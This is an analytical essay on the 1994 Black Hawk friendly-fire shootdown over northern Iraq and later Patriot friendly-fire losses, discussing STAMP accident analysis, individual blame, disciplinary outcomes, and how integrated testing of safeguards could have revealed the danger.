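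The other common complaint is that STAMP does not rank causes. Defense Secretary William Perry summarized the shootdown as having four causes: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew failed to intervene, the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations, and the IFF systems failed. Leveson argues that reducing the accident to such a list and assigning blame "inhibits learning", because people then fix the symptoms without changing the organization that produced them. Dulac and colleagues go further and write that talking about the causes of an accident "makes no sense in this view".

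Leveson is right about the danger of short lists, but the official account was broader than this contrast suggests. Perry's third cause is organizational, and GAO said the Board's report "focused on command and control problems". The more radical claim seems wrong. STAMP analyses are full of causal statements, such as that the pilots did not receive the schedule because a channel was missing, and without such statements the analyses would give no reason to change anything.

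Refusing to rank causes is easier to defend. The official report on an airliner accident near Cali, Colombia, named four probable causes and four contributing factors. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer found 55 relevant events and states in that report, and they knew of no generally accepted logical method for sorting the important necessary causes from the less important ones. If each cause was necessary for the accident, there is no basis in logic alone for ranking them.

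An organization with limited money still has to decide what to fix first, but it can rank remedies instead of causes. After the shootdown, the Air Force required AWACS controllers to broadcast the locations of friendly helicopters to all aircraft at regular intervals. On 14 April, even an approximate broadcast that two Black Hawks were on their way to Irbil could have made up for the missing schedule, the missing handover and the dropped symbol. Better photographs in recognition training would have helped only in the few seconds when the pilots were looking at the helicopters. Leveson's analysis contains the material for such a comparison, but she does not make it.

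## Were individuals to blame?

Leveson thinks assigning blame gets in the way of learning from accidents, yet her analysis in *Engineering a Safer World* lists eight inadequate decisions by the lead F-15 pilot alone. The missing schedule and the AWACS crew's silence explain why he and his wingman expected no friendly helicopters, but not why the two pilots went from first reporting a radar contact to firing in eight minutes without asking their superiors for guidance.

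### The case against the pilots

The Airspace Control Order required the F-15 pilots to make a radio call to the Airborne Command Element, and the simplest charge against them is that they never made it. According to GAO, the Board had evidence that both pilots had read the order. The Airborne Command Element learned of the intercept only by overhearing the lead pilot and the zone controller.

The pilots also looked too briefly, for no more than four seconds each on a single pass. The lead pilot told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters were not acting hostile. He thought they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he acknowledged that Syria and Iran flew Hinds too.

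In *Fratricide: The Result of Undisciplined Aggressiveness* (1996), Thomas Owskey, an Air Force lieutenant colonel studying at the Army War College, gives a detail that is not in GAO's review. He writes that the lead pilot first radioed "Hind", then corrected himself to "Hip", a Soviet-designed transport helicopter, and then asked his wingman to confirm a Hind. This account needs some caution because the paper has some factual slips, such as swapping the code names for Zakhu and Irbil. If the account is right, the pilot changed his mind about the type twice in quick succession, which was a good reason to look again.

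The F-15 pilots had time to make another pass, which would have taken only a minute or two, or to follow the helicopters. The helicopters were flying slowly away from the Kurdish security zone, and both pilots testified that a Hind was little or no threat to an F-15. The Mission Director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refueled and come back before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. That may be optimistic, because the helicopters could have turned due south.

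The lead pilot feared ground fire and hitting a hillside, so he stayed high for as long as he could and dropped down only briefly. Those fears are a fair explanation for his short look, but having had only a short look, he had less reason to be sure of what he saw.

Some officials blamed rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only fighter kill and all of those over Bosnia, and two F-16s were due in the no-fly zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The general in command of the task force thought this had hurried the F-15 pilots, because involving their superiors would have taken time and lost them the shot. Nobody can check this claim about motive, and the general had an interest in making it, since the Air Force disciplined him too. Leveson cites research showing that people high in an organization tend to blame accidents on the workers. The F-15 squadron's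 operations officer is a more persuasive witness, because he had good reason to defend his colleagues. He told GAO that they had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions.

### The order to break off a week earlier

On about 7 April, F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi fighter they believed was inside the no-fly zone. The Airborne Command Element on duty overheard them. He had worked out that the aircraft was outside the zone, and he suspected it was bait for a trap. He told the pilots to "knock off" the intercept, but they did not respond to several calls. He then ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base, and they went back to the patrol point.

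That evening several F-15 pilots, including the ones he had stopped, asked him whether he was a "combat player" and whether officers in his post were too cautious. At the next meeting of detachment commanders, the director of operations told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's decisions were final and that pilots had to follow the Airspace Control Order.

This makes it much harder to excuse the missing call on 14 April as a forgotten formality. The wingman commanded the F-15 squadron, so he was the obvious person to hear the reminder. GAO could not establish that he was at the meeting, although officials said every fighter pilot in the operation knew about the incident.

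There were other signs of poor discipline. The officer who had ordered the pilots to break off told GAO that near-collisions, unsafe takeoffs and unsafe refueling had led to the safety meeting about flight discipline. He said the meeting took place in late February or early March. Leveson puts it a week before the shootdown, perhaps confusing it with what followed the break-off order. The general testified that most of the people he sent home for breaking rules were F-15 pilots. He had also asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but the commander who controlled those posts said he could not spare one.

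### What the Board left out

The Board's report did not mention the pilots' duty to call the Airborne Command Element. The Board's senior legal advisor told GAO that the members knew about the duty but did not think the pilots' failure to call was a significant cause, because the officer already knew about the intercept. He added that by then such calls "may not have been common practice". The first reason is weak because an officer who overhears a conversation may wait to see what happens, but has to answer a pilot who asks for guidance.

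The Board could also have avoided its mistake about this officer's authority. It cited testimony from an air commander who had left the post several days before the shootdown, and its report left out contrary testimony from his successor. The standing order of December 1993 described directions from the Airborne Command Element as "final".

The Board did not know about the director of operations' reminder after the break-off incident, and its report did not discuss F-15 discipline or the rivalry with the F-16s. GAO did not think this information would have changed the Board president's conclusion, but it might have raised more questions about the pilots in the later disciplinary proceedings. The omissions mattered because the inquiry into the pilots took no testimony of its own and relied on the Board's evidence.

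Joan Piper, whose daughter Laura was a 25-year-old Air Force intelligence officer aboard one of the helicopters, made a more serious accusation. In *A Chain of Events*, whose subtitle includes the words "government cover-up", she accuses the Air Force of mishandling the case. She also raised possible violations that the Board did not discuss. The general testified that fighters had to stay above 10,000 feet that day unless he approved an exception, and that the F-15s had left the AWACS potentially exposed by going down after the helicopters. Leveson found no other account that mentioned the altitude violation, and nobody investigated whether the pilots knew of the limit.

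GAO's findings support Piper's complaint that the official account was incomplete, but not the claim of a cover-up. GAO found no evidence that anyone had improperly influenced the Board. It could not fully check the disciplinary decisions because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had made them.

An Air Force task force put more weight on individuals. More than 120 people spent over 30,000 hours on the review, mainly to find out whether the shootdown reflected a larger problem in the service. They concluded that it did not, and pointed to breakdowns in performance by the AWACS crew and the F-15 pilots. Yet they recommended retraining and recertifying every AWACS crew in the Air Force, which seems inconsistent with a problem confined to one crew.

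### Did the pilots break the rules of engagement?

Owskey says the F-15 pilots broke the rules of engagement (ROE) in three ways: they did not contact the director of operations or his representative, did not carry out the visual identification correctly, and had seen no hostile act. The Board's president, however, wrote that the lead pilot fired while "acting within the specified ROE".

Eflein, an Air Force lawyer, argues that if the Board's president was right, the rules of engagement were badly flawed. She distinguishes conduct-based rules, which let a pilot fire only at an aircraft that commits a hostile act or clearly intends to, from status-based rules, which let a pilot fire at any enemy aircraft. Crew members told the Board that they were allowed to attack any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel except those with medical markings. She concludes that the rules were based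 on status and so were much like wartime rules, although Iraqi helicopters had not entered the area since the flight ban began.

Other operations had stricter rules. Over Bosnia, NATO pilots could fire on military aircraft only after repeated warnings and with radioed permission from a headquarters in Italy. Over southern Iraq, fighters needed clearance from an AWACS before attacking fixed-wing aircraft. Eflein found neither safeguard in the north. The general could have tightened the rules for his own pilots. According to the commander of the helicopter detachment, the general used to tell people he flew with that there was never a need to shoot at a helicopter. He did not make this an order. Eflein writes that accountability "begins at the top of the chain of command".

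The full text of the rules is secret, so her conclusion about them relies on crews' descriptions. The Board found that some crews had an "oversimplified" understanding of the rules, so their testimony is good evidence of what they believed but weaker evidence of what the rules required. Leveson's reconstruction includes conditions these witnesses did not mention, such as considering whether an aircraft was lost or in distress. Owskey's third charge holds only if the written rules really did take conduct into account.

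His second charge holds on either reading. Even the permissive version required a positive identification, and Eflein accepts that poor identification passes would arguably put the pilots outside the rules. The first charge does describe a breach of the Airspace Control Order, but the duty GAO documents was to report. It is less clear whether the pilots also had to wait for permission. The Airborne Command Element thought they did unless they faced an immediate threat, while the lead pilot testified that once he was sure he had found Hinds, "the next step was to shoot them down". Eflein points out that rules of engagement normally permit a pilot to fire without obliging him to.

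### What happened to the 14 officers

Two Air Force commands investigated seven officers each. GAO, which did not judge whether the penalties were appropriate, lists the results.

| Officers | First outcome | Air Force Chief of Staff's action, August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | Letter of reprimand | Negative evaluation and three years' disqualification from flying |
| F-15 wingman | Letter of reprimand, after dismissal of homicide and dereliction charges | Negative evaluation and three years' disqualification from flying |
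| AWACS senior director | Acquittal at a court-martial | Negative evaluation and at least three years off aircraft control |
| Enroute controller and zone controller | Letters of reprimand | Negative evaluations and at least three years off aircraft control |
| Mission crew commander and Airborne Command Element | Letters of reprimand | None |
| AWACS squadron commander | Retirement without an expected promotion | None |
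| Mission Director | None | None |
| Task force commander | Letter of admonition and transfer to a post without command | Negative evaluation |
| Task force director of plans and policy | Letter of counseling and loss of a medal | None |
| Air component commander, director of operations and intelligence officer | A letter of admonition for one of them | Negative evaluation for the air component commander |

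The investigation of the AWACS officers was much more thorough than that of the pilots. Its hearing took evidence from 48 witnesses, while prosecutors at the wingman's hearing called only the lead pilot, whom they had given immunity in exchange for his testimony. The inquiry into the pilots had named involuntary manslaughter as a possible offense for both, but only the wingman was ever charged, although the lead pilot had misidentified the helicopters and fired first.

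The senior director, Captain Jim Wang, was the only officer to stand trial. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* (1995) that prosecutors replayed a recording from one AWACS terminal, which seemed to show green dots, the sign for friendly aircraft, where the helicopters had been. Wang testified that he saw no green dots on his own screen, and radar operators supported him. His lawyer called him a scapegoat for a whole system's failure. On 20 June 1995, ten officers acquitted him after five hours.

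The Chief of Staff's review came out seven weeks later, six days after victims' families and others raised concerns at a House hearing. He said the military justice process had worked, but several officers' performance evaluations did not show that they had fallen below Air Force standards. Flight International described the new evaluations as career-ending. Wang lost his work as a controller as a result, despite his acquittal. His acquittal and the action against him are compatible, because an officer can do a job badly without committing a crime. It is harder to see why the Chief of Staff acted against two junior controllers but not against the mission crew commander or the Airborne Command Element, who were senior to them and had also received reprimands.

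### Can a system explanation and individual fault both be true?

According to the summary of Snook's book, "no culprit emerged". Much of the reasoning that cleared people in these proceedings depended on what someone else had done. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The wingman escaped trial because a hearing officer thought the lead pilot had already announced the attack. The Army considered acting against the task force's chief of staff, a colonel, but its lawyer advised against it, partly because the chief of staff had relied on experienced colonels below him.

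One would expect that result from proceedings that consider separately whether each person was guilty of an offense. But one party's fault does not reduce another's. If a driver speeds down a road that a town has negligently left unlit and hits someone, the driver is just as careless despite the town's negligence. Similarly, the staff officers' failure to pass on the helicopters' schedule explains what the pilots believed, but the pilots are still answerable for how little they did to check that belief.

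Snook's view that everyone behaved as expected would count in the pilots' favor if other competent pilots would have done the same. The Board's reenactment suggests that such pilots might well have failed to recognize a Black Hawk. The decision to fire is harder to defend. Eflein reports that the same squadron once met a Russian aircraft that was not on its flowsheet, identified it correctly by eye and held its fire. The lead pilot had also intercepted a United Nations helicopter over Bosnia without shooting at it. Those aircraft may have been easier to recognize, but the episodes show that F-15 pilots could handle an aircraft they had not been told about.

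The missing radio call could be another case of practical drift. If the Board's legal advisor was right that such calls had become uncommon, commanders share the fault for letting the rule lapse. But the Airborne Command Element testified that fighter pilots normally asked for his help when they investigated an aircraft. The director of operations had also restated the rule a week before the shootdown, so drift is a poor excuse if the two pilots had heard about it.

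### Would the call have saved the helicopters?

GAO wrote that it was "difficult to predict" whether the outcome would have been different if the pilots had contacted the Airborne Command Element directly. The officer in that role could not read the radar display, thought the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone and suspected an Iraqi trap. He might have approved the attack if the pilots had told him they had found two Hinds.

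The duty to report began with the intercept of an unidentified aircraft, so the pilots should have called at about 11:22, eight minutes before they fired. The AWACS began receiving friendly replies from the helicopters at about 11:23. The order required the Airborne Command Element to pass such reports to the Mission Director at Incirlik. The joint operations center there had the helicopters' times and destinations. An early call would probably have led someone to realize the helicopters were friendly, or at least have delayed the attack. A call at 11:28, after the lead pilot had reported Hinds, would have been much less likely to do either, especially since the pilots a week earlier had ignored the first few orders to stop.

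GAO's doubt therefore weakens the claim that this one broken rule caused the deaths, though the pilots still broke it. It also shows that enforcing the rule would not have been enough, because the officer at the other end of the radio needed the helicopters' schedule and some way to read the display. Holding fire and following the helicopters would have kept the 26 people alive for the time being, whatever the officer knew.

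### Punishment and prevention

Whether to punish someone depends on what they knew and could have done. The pilots had apparently read the rule, they had time to follow it, and following it took one radio call. That seems enough to justify a reprimand and the loss of flying duties. A homicide charge is much harder to justify, because several people and documents had led the pilots to believe that no friendly aircraft were there, and they seem to have believed they were attacking Iraqis.

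Preventing another shootdown depended on the conditions the next crew would face. Removing the two pilots would have left their replacements with the same flowsheet, radios and recognition slides. Commanders began changing these conditions the day after the shootdown, without waiting to find out who was guilty. They added the helicopters' flight times to the Air Tasking Order and restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters. Other early measures included painting white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades and giving their crews radios that let them talk to fighters.

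Leveson goes further, writing that "Blame is the enemy of safety". Her analysis doesn't fully support this, because it lists poor enforcement of discipline among the failures of control. Pilots who can ignore the Airborne Command Element without consequences will soon stop treating him as a safeguard. GAO mentions no penalty for the pilots who ignored him on 7 April, when a penalty might have done the most good.

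Her claim that blame makes people less open is better supported. On the day of the shootdown, the general began a safety investigation, in which witnesses would have been promised confidentiality. The same day, the defense secretary ordered an accident investigation, which allowed more public disclosure, and the Air Force dropped the safety investigation. Witnesses then testified under oath, knowing that prosecutors could use what they said. The public got 25 volumes of evidence, but investigators lost their best chance of a frank account from the two pilots.

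The families would probably have learned much less from a confidential inquiry. Their refusal to accept the official version also helped efforts to prevent similar accidents. Leveson says her fuller analysis was possible only because people outside the military, including some of the victims' relatives, had uncovered the facts themselves.

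## What test could have revealed the danger beforehand?

Commanders could have added the Black Hawks' flight times to the Air Tasking Order a month or a year before the shootdown, but nobody had seen what could happen without them. On 13 April, the day before the shootdown, most of the operation's safeguards would probably have passed if tested individually, but a test that made them all deal with one unscheduled helicopter flight would probably have gone badly.

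### Testing the safeguards one at a time

A component test checks one device, program or person against its own specification. The table gives a plausible component test for each main safeguard. The results are guesses based on what investigators found later.

| Safeguard | Component test | Likely result | What the test would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowsheet | Compare it with the Air Tasking Order | Pass, since the order gave no helicopter times to copy | Another office on the same base had the times |
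| Fighter sweep | Ask F-15 pilots who may enter the no-fly zone before them | Pass, if they answered "nobody" | The helicopters had an exemption |
| AWACS tracking | Have a crew track jets in a simulator | Pass | Crews did not hand helicopters over to the zone controller |
| Radios | Transmit and receive on each set | Pass | Army and Air Force crews could not talk to each other |
| IFF | Query each aircraft's equipment with a test set | Pass, except perhaps for the wingman's Mode IV display | The two services had different instructions about Mode I codes |
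| Visual identification | Show pilots recognition slides | Probably a pass | Black Hawks look different at 450 knots, from above and with external fuel tanks |
| Airborne Command Element | Check his experience and authority | Pass | He was waiting for a call that the pilots did not make |

Harder component tests would have found more. Asking the Airborne Command Element to point out a helicopter on his display would have shown within a minute that he could not read the symbols. The Board reenacted the identification passes in what GAO describes as filmed runs at various heights, distances and angles. Any fighter wing could have run that component test too in 1993.

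Other problems would have appeared only when someone compared two parts of the operation. A clerk with both versions of the Air Tasking Order could have spotted the missing Mode I code, and two crews on the ground could have discovered in minutes that their radios did not connect. These checks take little effort, but somebody has to think of each one. The seven safeguards in the table make 21 pairs, and some of the worst mismatches were between the Army and the Air Force. Stars and Stripes reported the Board's finding that no single agency was responsible for coordinating the movements of the fighters and the helicopters. So no office had the job of checking the pairs that involved both services.

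### An integrated test

An integrated test has crews, procedures and equipment work together on a realistic task, so it can reveal mismatches that testers didn't anticipate. A useful test in early 1994 could have started with an Army crew asking, through its usual channels, to fly to a town deep in the no-fly zone. An AWACS crew on its first day in the operation would have controlled the airspace, and two F-15s would have arrived to sweep it. Everyone would have used that day's real orders, codes and radios, and the F-15 pilots would have known only what their flowsheet, briefing and radio calls had told them.

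The test would need a training range with mountains like those in northern Iraq and missiles that cannot launch, because nobody should send armed fighters toward a helicopter their pilots don't know about. Observers aboard the AWACS and the helicopters would need their own radio channel to stop a run. Organizers of a live exercise normally brief every crew on who will be in the air, but that briefing would remove the fault they were trying to find. Only the observers could know the plan, and they would have to keep it out of the normal channels.

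Some runs should also include helicopters playing Iraqi Hinds. If the F-15 pilots knew that every helicopter on the range was friendly, they could pass the test by never shooting. With both kinds of helicopter in the test, testers could count how often pilots fired on friendly ones and how often they failed to fire on hostile ones.

| What to measure | What counts as failure | Result on 14 April |
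|---|---|---|
| When the F-15 pilots learn of the helicopter flight | After they enter the no-fly zone, or never | Never |
| Where the pilots and controllers think friendly aircraft are | Anyone who could start or stop an attack leaves out the helicopters or puts them in the wrong place | Nobody is known to have had the right picture |
| Time from the first friendly IFF reply on the AWACS to a warning | More than one minute | No warning in seven minutes |
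| Whether the helicopter and fighter crews can talk | They cannot make contact | They had no working channel |
| Whether the pilots report the unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element | No report before they arm their missiles | No report |
| What the pilots decide | A simulated shot at a friendly helicopter, or a Hind taken for a friendly one | They shot down both Black Hawks |

The one-minute limit is arbitrary, but testers should set a limit before the flight so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. Asking people during the run where they thought the aircraft were would reveal the test, so testers could have them mark a map as soon as the run ended.

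The organizers should count the run as failed if any one of these things goes wrong, even if the pilots recognize the Black Hawks at the last moment. Otherwise the organizers might record a success when five safeguards had failed and the sixth had barely worked.

Such a run might not have ended in a simulated shootdown, since Black Hawks had flown deep into the no-fly zone many times without being shot down. But the missing schedule, the incompatible radios and the AWACS crews' habits with helicopters were standing problems, so the run would very likely have failed on several of the earlier measures. One failure would have been enough to show that the danger existed, but passing once would have been much weaker evidence of safety, especially since a new AWACS crew arrived about every month.

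The US military held a similar trial 17 months after the shootdown. Stone's *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team* describes this live evaluation, which ran near Gulfport, Mississippi, from 4 to 15 September 1995. It included an AWACS, F-15s, Navy cruisers and helicopters on both sides. The organizers wanted to reduce friendly fire without making the services' weapons less effective, so they too cared about both kinds of mistake.

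The Gulfport trial could reveal incompatible equipment and tactics. It was less suited to finding the problems in northern Iraq, because those lay partly in one headquarters' paperwork and in habits that had developed there over three years. The participants also knew that identification was being tested, which probably made them more careful about it.

Later exercises tested interactions between systems more directly. The U.S. Air Force's *Team evaluates combat identification* describes one that examined targets on which two systems disagreed. For example, a radar aircraft and a drone might find the same enemy ground target but report positions a kilometer apart. Analysts recorded nearly everything and looked for the root cause of the inconsistent data. A test of either system alone might not show such a disagreement.

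Trials like these are expensive. In the Defense Science Board's *Report of the DSB Task Force on Combat Identification*, a panel of Pentagon advisers asked for another $25 million a year for test support. It also wanted to put the team that ran the Gulfport trial and the military's joint identification office under one senior officer.

### How good scores can hide a joint failure

Testing each safeguard separately can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose an operation has four safeguards against friendly fire, each of which misses 5% of the time, and one dangerous encounter happens each day. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same encounter is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million.

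Now suppose that on 1% of days some shared condition raises every safeguard's miss rate to 50%. To keep the average at 5%, the miss rate on the other 99% of days must be about 4.5%. On a bad day, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Since one day in a hundred is bad, this adds about 6 in 10,000 to the overall chance of a joint failure. The good days add only about 4 in a million. Joint failure is now roughly 100 times as likely as before, although each safeguard still scores 95% in its own test.

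Random testing of the whole system might not reveal this either. A trial of 30 randomly chosen days has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of including no bad days. Even a bad day usually passes without a joint failure, so the chance that the trial includes such a failure is only about 2%.

Testers who suspect what the shared condition is can do much better by creating it on purpose. In ten runs under that condition, each safeguard would miss about five times, compared with its average of one miss in 20 runs. Testers could then see the danger without waiting for all four safeguards to fail at once.

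In northern Iraq, a helicopter flight far beyond Zakhu was such a shared condition, because it could weaken the schedule, the AWACS tracking, the IFF and the visual identification all at once. The example's miss rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example may even be too optimistic, because it treats the four misses on a bad day as independent. On 14 April, one miss helped cause the next. The AWACS crew's silence, for example, made the pilots more confident that no friendly aircraft were nearby.

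### What 50,000 hours without an accident were worth

Before the shootdown, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. The rule of three in statistics shows how low an accident rate such a record can establish. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per flying hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without an accident, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

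For 50,000 hours, the limit is 6 accidents per 100,000 hours. The record was therefore barely compatible with an average of three major accidents every 50,000 hours.

Even that limit applies only if conditions stay the same, and over northern Iraq they did not. The last person actively coordinating the helicopters with the air staff left in January 1994. If the flying was spread evenly over the operation, crews flew only about 4,000 hours between then and the shootdown. The limit for those hours alone would be about 75 accidents per 100,000 hours, more than ten times as high.

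Flying hours are also a poor measure of exposure to this danger, because fighters did most of the flying and an hour with no helicopter near them gave no evidence of what would happen when they met one. A more useful measure would be how often fighters had come across a helicopter they had not been told about. If that had happened 100 times without a shot (another invented figure), the chance of a shootdown in each such meeting could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

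In the four-safeguard example, a clean record reveals little about dependent failures. If the misses were independent, the invented operation would have a 99% chance of getting through 1,109 days, the length of the real operation's clean record, without a joint failure. With the shared bad condition, the operation would be 100 times as dangerous but would still have about a 50% chance. A commander looking back on those 1,109 days would therefore have only weak evidence about which kind of operation it was.

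### Which corrective actions addressed interactions?

The Defense Department and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions, according to GAO. Several of the earliest addressed the connections between the Army and the Air Force.

- **Flight times.** Publishing the helicopters' times helped only if the helicopters kept to them, so Army crews now had to follow the published routes and schedules, at some cost in flexibility.
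- **Radios.** Until every Black Hawk had a radio that could reach the fighters, fighter pilots had to stay on a shared frequency in the ordinary, non-hopping mode.
- **Mode IV checks.** No aircraft could enter the no-fly zone until its crew had spoken confirmation of a good Mode IV reply. This amounted to a small integrated test before every flight into the zone, since the transponder, the codes and the equipment sending the query all had to work together. But the check was with the AWACS, so it did not test the F-15s' own interrogators, which had been among the suspects.
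- **Lost contact.** Helicopter crews had to confirm radio contact with the AWACS at least every 20 minutes in flight. If they could not, they had to climb until they had a clear line to it. This dealt with the mountains, at the price of leaving the cover that hid the helicopters from Iraqi radar.

Other measures improved one safeguard at a time. White stripes on the rotor blades made a Black Hawk easier to recognize from above. In January 1996 fighter units received training software that, unlike the old slides, could show an aircraft from many angles and in all its configurations. The Air Force had recertified every AWACS crew by 13 October 1994, and by August 1996 it had raised the number of crews from 28 to 40. Better-trained and less tired controllers would help in any emergency. Recertification may also have prepared them for a helicopter deep in the no-fly zone, but GAO does not describe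 the scenarios the examiners used.

After the shootdown, the task force made one colonel the air component commander and gave him no other command, a change that probably mattered more than it sounds. The previous commander had also been commanding two wings, and according to the general in charge of the task force, the director of operations was in effect doing the air component commander's job. The change gave the person with tactical control of both helicopters and fighters more time to find out whether they were coordinated.

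It is hard to tell how well the reforms worked. A team from the European Command flew with F-15, Black Hawk and AWACS units in the early summer of 1994 and made more than 40 recommendations. A second team visited in October 1995, after 18 months of reforms, and made 166 more. Both reports are classified, so it is unclear whether the second team found serious new problems or was simply more thorough. GAO mentions no exercise that repeated the encounter of 14 April under the new rules, which would have been the most direct test of them.

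### Could testers have thought of it?

The right test is easier to design after an accident. In March 1994, testers would have had many other dangers to consider, including Iraqi missiles, midair collisions and the unsafe refueling that had already worried commanders. They could not have tested every combination of conditions, because ten conditions that can each be normal or unusual make 1,024 combinations, and each test of this kind would take days to arrange.

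They would have had some basis for choosing a combination, though. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study for Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, put friendly fire at 24% of American combat deaths in that war. Someone worried about friendly fire over Iraq could have started by asking which friendly aircraft the fighter pilots knew least about. The Air Tasking Order suggested the Black Hawks, because it listed their times only "as required".

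The helicopter crews had also raised the problem themselves. Army pilots complained in October 1993 about radar lock-ons, which fighter pilots use to track a target closely, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite. The lead F-15 pilot locked on to the helicopters on 14 April 1994 before querying their IFF, so the complaints had described the opening steps of the attack. The Army pilots had also identified one of the missing safeguards, a way to talk to the fighters.

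This evidence is limited because the testimony came after the shootdown, when the complaints looked much more important than they may have sounded in October. Every lock-on had also ended without a shot, so an officer could have taken them as proof that fighter pilots checked their targets properly. A test was the way to find out whether they did. Lock-ons were more common than accidents, so commanders would have learned more from counting them and noting why each pilot held fire than they did from the accident-free hours.

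The AWACS crew trained in a simulator session whose outdated list of friendly aircraft left out Black Hawks. The omission suggests that the people who prepared AWACS crews were not thinking about Army helicopters at all. But the session also shows that the Air Force already had a place to rehearse the encounter and needed little imagination to do so. If someone had updated the list, a later session might have included two Black Hawks. A simulator for AWACS crews could not have revealed the radio mismatch or the gap in the F-15 pilots' flowsheet, but it could have shown what a new crew did when a helicopter disappeared behind a mountain.

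Testers could therefore have thought of the general situation of fighters meeting a helicopter that nobody had told them about. The F-16 squadron that collected the helicopters' times to avoid collisions had already considered something close to it. Nobody could have predicted the one-second Mode IV reply or that the AWACS crew would remove the symbol a minute before the first radar contact. Testers would not have needed to predict these details, since the purpose of flying the test would have been to see what the crews and equipment did.

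It is much less likely that anyone would have approved the test. Eflein quotes the Secretary of the Air Force, Sheila Widnall, writing in 1993 that flying in support of UN peacekeeping had not needed special training and that "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient." The long record without an accident seemed to support her. The general commanding the task force was the obvious person to order a test because he had authority over both the Army crews and the fighter squadrons, but he believed the AWACS crews were already following the helicopters.

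## Have later friendly-fire losses followed the same pattern?

As in 1994, the people who fired in later shootdowns knew too little about the friendly aircraft near them. But the later cases are poor examples of accidents without failed components, because investigators have published causes for three of them and concluded that identification equipment was faulty in two.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

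On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. A Patriot battery is a ground unit that tracks aircraft and missiles with radar and computers, and its crew decides whether to fire. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, applies STAMP to this shootdown. It draws on the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry and a Pentagon advisory panel, so it adds interpretation but no new facts.

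The Tornado was descending steeply toward its base when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to trust the system and react quickly. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. The RAF board thought the computer might have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

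The battery's Mode IV interrogator was working, but the RAF board deduced that the Tornado's IFF was not, because a good Mode IV reply would have prevented the classification. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures might not have set off a cockpit warning. So a component probably did fail, although the board inferred this mainly from the missing replies.

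The battery crew had almost no other way to identify the Tornado when its transponder did not reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to battalion headquarters. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which would have taken too long. Nor had anyone loaded the codes for Mode I, which all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy treats this as the loss of a second check, but a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode I too. The data link probably mattered more, because it could have provided an identification that did not depend on the Tornado's equipment.

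Two of the safeguards that the 1994 operation lacked were partly in place in 2003, but they didn't help. One was liaison between the air and land commands, which had staff at each other's headquarters. The approach procedure for the Tornado's base, which the crew followed correctly, still didn't account for where the Patriots were.

The other was an IFF check in flight. A British missile unit normally checked aircraft as they left the base, but it did not report the Tornado or log a fault, and nobody seems to have treated the missing report as a warning. After the loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a positive challenge and reply after every takeoff. The Americans had adopted much the same rule over northern Iraq nine years earlier.

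McCarthy also points out that a ground crew can't discover a wrong code by testing a transponder against the codes they have just loaded. Such a test couldn't have revealed the Black Hawks' wrong Mode I code in 1994 either.

Snook's practical drift doesn't fit this case well. McCarthy argues that systems naturally become riskier over time and cites the transponder fault and the missing communications as examples. But a fault on one aircraft and a late shipment are sudden changes. Commanders also knowingly let the battery operate without its data link because nearby troops needed protection from Iraqi missiles.

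### Rare missiles and common aircraft

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot's record for the whole war. According to McCarthy's summary, Patriot crews successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong half the time it raises an alarm. If it mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms over 41,000 sorties, compared with nine real missiles. A crew trained to trust every alarm would fire at more friendly aircraft than missiles. The real error rate is unknown, and not every flight passed near a Patriot, but the example shows why a system designed for heavy missile attacks was risky among so many friendly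 aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

It also found that Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises and that no one had produced a robust fix. In this case, the services went to war with a danger that tests had already revealed.

### Two batteries that agreed

Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Newdick (2026) writes in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* that one battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the center coordinating air defense, where staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming toward it. Newdick quotes a summary of the official report, which says the operators grew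 "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The center then ordered two launches.

They were all detecting the same object, but their agreement did not show that it was a missile. Two batteries of the same type are likely to misjudge the same jet in the same way, so the second report added less evidence than it seemed to. The wingman's "Tally two" in 1994 had a similar weakness.

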